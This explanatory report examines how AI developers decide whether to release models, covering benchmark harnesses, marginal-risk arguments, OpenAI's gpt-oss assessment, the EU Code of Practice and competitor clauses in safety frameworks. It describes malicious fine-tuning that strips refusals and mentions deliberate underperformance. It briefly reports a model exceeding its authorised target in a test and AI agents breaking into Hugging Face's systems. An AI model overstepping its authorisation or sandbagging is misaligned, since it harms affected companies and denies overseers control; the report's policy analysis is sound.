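# Release decisions for AI models and the role of comparative benchmark reporting

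## What a release decision is and where benchmark comparisons enter it

A release decision is a company's choice of whether to make a trained AI model available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, and checking who holds an account. When making this decision, developers usually compare the model's test scores with those of models already available, and they later publish much the same comparison in the launch announcement.

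A developer deciding whether to release a model can deploy it, delay it, restrict it or add mitigations, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). At Meta, a leadership team makes this decision, according to the company's framework as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The team reads an assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation, then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

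### Forms of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. Four forms of access matter most for this report.

The most closed option is internal use, where only the developer's staff work with the model. Even internal use can require safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger stricter safeguards or limits on release. At its highest threshold, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it does not plan to deploy the model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

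In a gated release, the developer gives access only to approved users and can withdraw it. Some outsiders may still gain access, since approved users can share screens and passwords, as Solaiman observed. Control over access also gives the developer power over its critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

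Paid access opens the model to anyone with an account, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can log use, cap the number of requests, close accounts and tighten a filter after launch.

Open-weight release gives all of that up. The weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further, including to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the weights or make anyone install a fix. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but that copies stored or rehosted elsewhere survive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev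 and colleagues, 2026) argued that because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, it should set more conservative triggers for concern before releasing weights. The same test results may therefore be acceptable for paid access but too high for open weights. Plans to release a model in stages can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

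### Benchmarks, harnesses and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and requires it to work out the rules. A benchmark score reflects the model together with its harness, the software around it during the test. The harness supplies prompts, tools and memory, and limits time or tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Many people call this software a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) documents how loosely practitioners use both words.

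The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra reached 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

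The effect is sometimes smaller. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two coding models through three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that each model's pass rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses. However, one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that it tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by letting the model retain its reasoning and compact its history, without changing the model itself. Weak elicitation loses a seller some publicity, but it is a more serious error in a risk assessment, because it makes the model look less able than a determined user will later find it to be. Seven of the twelve company safety policies that METR compared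 therefore state an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate the model.

Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a document that reports a model's capabilities, its risks and the tests they ran. Some cards are long, such as Anthropic's 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview. Results are first-party if the model's own developer measured them and third-party if someone else did, such as ARC Prize.

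### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer can assess a model's absolute risk, which is the whole risk it poses regardless of what else is available, or its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and provide little data for estimating absolute risk.

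Suppose that criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks each year without AI, and that model A, already on sale, enables 10 more, for a total of 110. A second developer finishes model B, which would also enable 10 attacks by itself, so its absolute risk is 10. But nine of the ten attackers who would use B could do the same work with A, so releasing B raises the total only to 111. B's marginal risk is therefore 1 compared with a world that already has A, and 10 compared with a world without AI. If nine more developers each release a model that adds one attack, the total rises to 120. AI-enabled attacks have then doubled from 10 to 20, although no release after A added more than one.

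Marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two baselines in the example pre-AI and post-AI, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. OpenAI's threshold for help with biological weapons refers to the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft's framework includes the open-weight models available now. A developer may also use human performance or its own previous model as the baseline.

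The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through the debate over open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much open models increase the risk of misuse beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by this increase. Companies have since applied the same reasoning to their competitors' models. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to rivals' models.

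Benchmark comparisons enter the release decision because, to argue that B adds little, B's developer has to know how capable A is. A, which belongs to someone else, is the reference model, the existing model with which the developer compares the new one. The developer can test A itself, if it has access, or rely on what A's maker has published. Williams and colleagues warned that model cards, papers and press releases may be incomplete, use methods that do not allow comparison, or exaggerate. If they exaggerate A's capabilities, the release of B looks safer than it is.

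### One table, two audiences

Comparative benchmark reporting, which means publishing a model's scores beside those of other models, has two kinds of reader. One is buyers, who want to know that a model is strong. OpenAI accordingly announced Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The passage did not name the harness, the software used to run the model on a test. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, read the results much as a customer would. He noted that Astra appeared to beat Anthropic's competing model, Fable, on most of OpenAI's "self-reported benchmarks". He added that the 99.9% came from a custom harness and that the default one gave 62.7%.

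Many readers saw only a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and didn't learn that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW, which had published the mismatched pair in its own launch coverage, later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still far above Sol.

People who judge risk, who may be the company's own reviewers, outside evaluators or regulators, read such a table for a different purpose. Under a marginal-risk rule, the reassuring result is that the new model is about level with something already available, which supports a case for releasing it with lighter safeguards. A developer therefore has reason to use its best harness on the launch page, where high scores help sell the model, and to emphasize in its risk assessment the tests where the model merely keeps pace. It could do both without falsifying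 anything. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra, for example, are 37 points apart, and both are genuine. A claim of strong performance that one company writes for its buyers can also become evidence in another company's risk assessment that the dangerous ability is already on the market.

This argument is inferred from incentives, and a documented case of one developer presenting the same model as strong to buyers and weak to risk reviewers would be stronger evidence. One reason to doubt it is that a company that has promised full elicitation would contradict that promise by showing its risk reviewers a poorly elicited score. Another is that the audiences overlap, since buyers care about a model's conduct as well as its strength. For example, the launch page for Astra included OpenAI's finding that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one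 test, compared with 0% for Astra.

### From staged release to withheld models

Comparisons with existing models played a part in the first well-known case of a developer holding back a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It cited the danger of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that the nine months gave OpenAI time to analyse risks at each size and gave everyone else time to adapt. Four universities and institutes studied misuse, bias and detection in the meantime. OpenAI found little evidence of misuse.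 But students elsewhere had replicated GPT-2, one group had published a similar model, and OpenAI conceded that motivated actors could reproduce its results whether or not it released the rest. Another company, AI21, made the argument from existing models using size instead of benchmark scores. It noted that the model behind its text-generation demo was equivalent in size to versions of GPT-2 and a similar model, GROVER, that were already public.

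Companies came to test a model, add safeguards and then ship it, rather than release it in stages. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces this shift through GPT-3, which OpenAI offered by API, and ChatGPT. After GPT-2, large developers more often kept the weights of their most powerful models closed, as Solaiman showed for the years to 2022. Meta, however, released its LLaMA models openly. From September 2023, companies also began to specify in advance which capabilities would require which safeguards, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Withholding returned in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work.

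Developers now have both precedents, and benchmark comparisons are relevant to each. Is it acceptable to release a model because it is weaker than another? If so, can benchmark scores show that it is weaker, when changing the harness can change the scores? Do the scores that developers publish fairly represent the ones they measured? And when a developer limits the release of a stronger model, what happens to the results it publishes?

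## The case for releasing a model that is no stronger than those available

Defenders of such a release argue from its consequences. A developer should release a model when the benefit the release adds exceeds the risk it adds, with both measured against the world in which the developer keeps the model to itself. If B stands for total benefit and R for total risk, the test is:

B(release) − B(no release) > R(release) − R(no release)

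The effect of releasing a model, good or bad, is the difference between what people can do with it and what they could already do without it. A model that scores no higher than its competitors should therefore add little risk, since anyone who wanted to misuse it could use a competitor instead.

The usual reason to release a model that is no stronger than those available is that it costs less, runs on the customer's own machines or does one job especially well. An overall comparison of scores can miss these advantages. But a criminal may also like a model that is cheap and runs in private, so the features that make the model useful can also make it more dangerous than its scores suggest. A developer therefore needs separate evidence for the benefit and for the risk.

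### What a trailing model can add

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one trailed o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b averages 81.3% on a knowledge test in 14 languages, compared with 88.8% for o3. The gap is wider in Yoruba, where gpt-oss-120b scores 62.4% and o3 scores 78.0%. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of a set of short factual questions.

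A model that is no stronger than those available can still be worth releasing if it is easier to run or adapt. The compressed weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 GB. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify the models and build products on them. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, the larger model nearly matched o3 and clearly beat o4-mini, a smaller closed model. OpenAI described this as a large improvement in the trade-off between performance and cost, and suggested that open models could matter most in global health, where privacy and cost limit what people can use. A clinic with a fixed budget and confidential records wants the best model it can afford to run on its own premises, and the strongest model overall may not be an option.

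*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* describes further benefits of having the weights. Researchers can keep a model and repeat an experiment on it, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire theirs. They can also study behaviour that a closed model's filters would suppress, as one group did when it simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech. Other companies can adapt the model to their own language or industry, decide for themselves what it should refuse, and avoid the cost of training one. Training Llama 2, Meta's open-weight series of 2023, took 3.3 million processor-hours, or about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices.

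The paper qualifies most of these benefits. Tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which developers of open models often don't release. These developers also see less of how people use their models, which may make the models harder to improve. Releasing weights also doesn't make the market for chips less concentrated.

A developer that counts only the risk a model adds to existing ones should count its benefit the same way. By August 2025 people could already download DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three capable open-weight models from Chinese companies. The benefit of gpt-oss was what it added to those, perhaps through its modest memory needs. But OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models on biological risk, and with its own closed models on general abilities. The model card therefore shows that gpt-oss is useful, but not how much it added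 to what was already available.

Few developers publicly weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Williams and colleagues noted that Meta says it considers benefits when deciding how to release models below its "critical" risk threshold. Most of the published method, however, concerns risk.

### Working out the added risk

The best-known method is the six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which adapts threat modelling from computer security and covers one kind of misuse at a time.

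1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a government work differently.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical, such as spam filters, and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm that open models make newly possible or that existing defences cannot handle.
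5. Ask how easily defences could adapt to the new risk, including with help from the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

The paper reaches opposite conclusions about two examples. One is the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long used fuzzers, which feed odd inputs to software until it breaks, and free tools such as Metasploit. Defenders can use language models for the same search, and one team had already used them to extend a popular fuzzer. The paper found no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk low.

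The other example is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. This harm also predates open models. People used Photoshop for it, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. But open image generators made the problem considerably worse, because users can retrain one on photographs of a particular person and share the retrained model with people who have no technical skill. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop. Developers cannot recall them, so the remaining defences are to target the retrained versions and to stop the images spreading.

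Neither verdict was based on a benchmark. An image generator could produce worse images than every closed model and still carry the risk in the second example, because that risk comes from how easily people can retrain the model and run it at home. It is reasonable to treat "no stronger than what exists" as meaning low marginal risk only where the model's strength limits the harm, as it may in designing a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network.

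The conclusion about vulnerabilities also dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview suggest that anyone applying the framework to a 2026 model would have to check those assumptions again.

The framework does not justify treating a lack of evidence for marginal risk as evidence that there is none, as developers sometimes do. The paper applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. It added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show an increase in risk. According to the paper, the framework also cannot settle a release decision, because it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, ignores the downsides of not releasing, and covers only dangers that people already know about.

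### Which world to compare with

The fourth step needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Besides the usual baselines, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* suggests using a hypothetical release of the same model in a more restricted form.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model, C, that it has trained. It removes C's refusals and asks novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one, and 24% succeed with C's help. The developer's rule is to release C if it raises the success rate by no more than 5 percentage points. The figures are invented.

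| Baseline | Novices who succeed | What C adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, no AI | 10% | +14 points | Hold back |
| C itself, on the developer's servers with safeguards | 12% | +12 points | Hold back the weights |
| Best models of 2023 | 14% | +10 points | Hold back |
| The developer's previous model | 17% | +7 points | Hold back |
| A rival's open-weight model | 22% | +2 points | Release |
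| Trained specialists without AI (share who succeed) | 60% | −36 points | Release |

The model is the same in every row. If the argument is about consequences, the right baseline is the world as it will be without the release. That world includes the rival's open-weight model, so this baseline favours release. Comparison with the 2023 baseline shows how much AI in general has raised the risk since then. Comparison with specialists shows whether C can replace an expert, but gives little information about how much C helps a novice. The restricted release matters whenever the developer could choose it, because offering C only on the developer's own servers might bring most of the benefit at much less risk.

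The rival's model counts as a baseline only to the extent that people can misuse it. If it were closed and its safeguards kept novices to 12%, releasing C would add 12 points even though the two models were equally capable. A developer that compared only the models' raw abilities would miss this increase. This is also why existing open-weight models make the firmest baselines, since nobody can restore their safeguards or withdraw the models.

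Other fields also reason from marginal risk. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This principle compares danger, which depends on brakes and signals as well as speed, whereas a table of benchmark scores compares ability. A new railway may also draw passengers away from an older, riskier one, while a new open-weight model leaves all the existing ones in circulation.

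Research on dangerous viruses is a closer parallel. Williams and colleagues observe that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low, though this would not apply to a novel pathogen. They also point out that such laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, while AI developers do not.

### Comparing with a model already judged safe

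The argument so far requires only that the reference model exist. A developer can make a more cautious argument by choosing a reference model that someone has assessed and found acceptable. If that finding was sound, and the new model is no more capable and no less protected, the new model should be acceptable too. This argument doesn't depend on what criminals can get elsewhere. It rests on a judgement about absolute risk, whereas the argument from the market takes the present level of risk as its baseline, whatever that level is.

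The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which calls this kind of comparison a relative capability assessment. A developer can use the comparison to show that a new model's risk is acceptable because the model is broadly less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. Alternatively, the developer can show that the new model performs about as well as one that particular safeguards made safe, and then apply similar safeguards.

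According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a model behind the frontier with those already available is usually enough. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can ask domain experts what stops a novice from causing severe harm, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes that obstacle. If no obstacle remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and measure how much the model helps. These tests take more time and expertise than the comparison, so a developer that can rely on the comparison alone saves a good deal of work.

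The effort saved by comparing models depends on good benchmarks, which should track broad ability, give similar results when someone rewords a question, and still distinguish between strong models. The report's examples include LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The report recommends that developers prompt both models the same way, check that neither was trained on the test questions, and find out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

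The report makes an exception for new kinds of ability. A model that can process images might help someone at a laboratory bench in a way that a text-only model cannot. Such a model could warrant thorough assessment even if it scores below the frontier on general benchmarks, because a model with a lower average score can still be the best at the one skill that matters.

The European Union has turned this reasoning into detailed conditions in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model",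 one risk at a time.

To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports.
- The developer making the comparison has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model on which it holds everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
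- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific ability, its scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase that brings no material increase in risk.
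- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, points to a material increase in risk.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

A developer that meets these conditions is exempt from some duties. It need not give independent evaluators free access to the model after launch. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the developer can skip independent external evaluation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says it need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. Under the Code, the developer may still release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it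 skipped.

Under these rules, a developer can rarely base its case on a rival's closed model, because it will seldom know enough about that model. An open-weight rival might qualify, although a developer can have the weights without knowing how the model was trained. Williams and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Code allows developers to assess safety risks relative to competitors. The rules are looser for older models. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having passed the full assessment, so its use depends on whether anyone has reasonable grounds for concern.

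On security, meaning protection of the weights against theft, the Code fully adopts the argument from the market. The European Commission exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption doesn't require anyone to have judged that open model safe. The reason is presumably that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free.

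### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of argument when it decided to release gpt-oss, and published the tests behind them. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe the model as released, which a determined attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

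The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b and trained it to comply with unsafe requests using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. Refusals fell to almost zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its performance on ordinary benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning, using public data and material prepared with experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text.

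Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained biology model with o3 and with the three open-weight rivals.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (know-how that is hard to find in print) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the 80% consensus score |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the 54% baseline |
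| Gryphon Free Response (long questions on biological threats) | Lower | Within noise of all three | Above the baseline of about 20% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Lower | Significantly higher | Below the 36.4% that marks the 80th percentile |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | No overall baseline |

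SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risk. The model card also places o3 first on Tacit Knowledge, though it used the final version of gpt-oss and the study used a slightly earlier one.

Retraining helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model finished 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI. On simulated networks that require an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker privately searching public code might be able to make that many attempts,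 but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that even the retrained versions of gpt-oss did not reach "High", the capability threshold below "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 supported this conclusion, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability and that their results "contributed to" the decision to release the model.

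The comparison with o3 can support only the first conclusion. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public couldn't use. It represented the most an attacker might get from the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. That makes it a sensible marker for a threshold, but it doesn't show that attackers already had an equivalent tool. Only a comparison with rival open-weight models could show that, and OpenAI made that comparison only in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the case for release there depended on gpt-oss remaining below High.

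The comparison with open-weight rivals has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rivals or give them the same tools, so they probably understated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. That strengthens the case for release. But they acknowledged that an attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they had, by using larger training sets, more elaborate tools or further training on the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Some of the differences were only a few points, about the size of the statistical noise.

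OpenAI did ask outsiders to look for such problems. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed an early draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. The reviewers called for a test whose answers a model could not have seen in training, which led to TroubleshootingBench.

The case for release can depend heavily on which models are available for comparison. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally better than that model. Partway through the assessment, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and cites their progress as its evidence that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same scores would have made a weaker case a few weeks earlier, so the new releases strengthened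 the safety case for gpt-oss without making the model safer. OpenAI did nothing improper by including Qwen and Kimi, since both were available by August.

OpenAI did not have to rely on the comparison with available models, because gpt-oss also stayed below a threshold that does not depend on what rivals release. The release is good evidence that a developer can carry out this kind of assessment in earnest. It is weaker evidence about the disputed case, in which a model crosses a danger threshold and its developer wants to release it anyway because others have already released such models.

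Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only thing that determines marginal risk, which affects the argument as a whole. They listed this among the study's limitations, since models may also differ in how easily people can run and retrain them. Ease of running and retraining made gpt-oss attractive despite its lower scores. The EU's conditions would take this difference into account. A developer trying to treat gpt-oss as "similarly safe" to o3 would pass or nearly pass on scores, but would then have to explain why it made no material difference that o3 ran on OpenAI's servers while anyone could download gpt-oss and remove its refusals.

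Wallace and colleagues also advised developers of open models to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Otherwise, they warned, a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical capability even if no single release made a clear jump.

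## The case against judging a model by what rivals have released

Some developers' safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to capabilities, have clauses that let them relax those safeguards if a competitor has a similarly capable model with weaker ones. These clauses apply to models that, unlike gpt-oss, have crossed a capability threshold, so the developer has already concluded that the danger is serious.

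The most detailed criticism comes from Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, who compared the clauses in October 2025. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, which other industries rarely do. They argue that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

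### What the clauses allow

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause a day after OpenAI added it.

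Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

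In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made its adoption of some protocols depend on whether others adopted them. The company removed that line in September 2025 but kept a passage that lets it lower the recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison into its threshold. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition. They were describing the 2025 DeepMind and Meta frameworks, and either company may have changed its framework since.

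In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps that change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

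Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. These include classifiers, access controls and security for the weights. Stronger measures, such as security able to stop a state from stealing the weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

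The reversal changes what Anthropic does when it doesn't know enough about its rivals. Under the old policy, a lack of information was a reason to keep strong safeguards, because Anthropic could not show that a rival's were weaker. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations where it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same, so a lack of information is now a reason to do only the minimum.

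The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy covers the case where Anthropic leads and the case where its competitors have strong safeguards, but not the case where a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. The old clause was written for this last case, which thezvi considers the most likely.

OpenAI has also announced a revision but has been less specific about it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, the foundation of its approach. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, with stricter monitoring and containment during training, but did not mention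 the clause. By November, it was also requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These steps make OpenAI's practice stricter but leave open what it would do if a rival released a comparable model with fewer safeguards.

### Three judgements about a rival

To use such a clause properly, a company must establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each judgement is difficult and note that the frameworks do not explain how companies would make them.

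Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic had the weights, the training records and its own testers, while a competitor would have had only public access and whatever Anthropic had published. Developers choose what to publish partly to impress customers. Companies can agree to test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, but a rival that neglects safeguards may be the least likely to cooperate.

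The rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers cannot study them, and outsiders cannot learn everything the developer did before release by sending the model test requests. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques, so a missing technique doesn't prove weaker protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't measure anyone else's.

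The third judgement requires a definition of "little". OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" increase in risk and Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" one, but neither company gave a number. A company relying on such a clause must also decide which safeguards to relax and how far.

A company that overrates its rival's model or underrates its rival's safeguards will relax its own safeguards too readily. Competition encourages both errors because they seem to justify spending less on safeguards. Even a company that is 80% sure of each of the three judgements should be only about 51% sure that all three are right, if the judgements are independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

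### Whether misuse would stay level

Suppose the company gets the first two judgements right, and a rival does offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing safeguards would then leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

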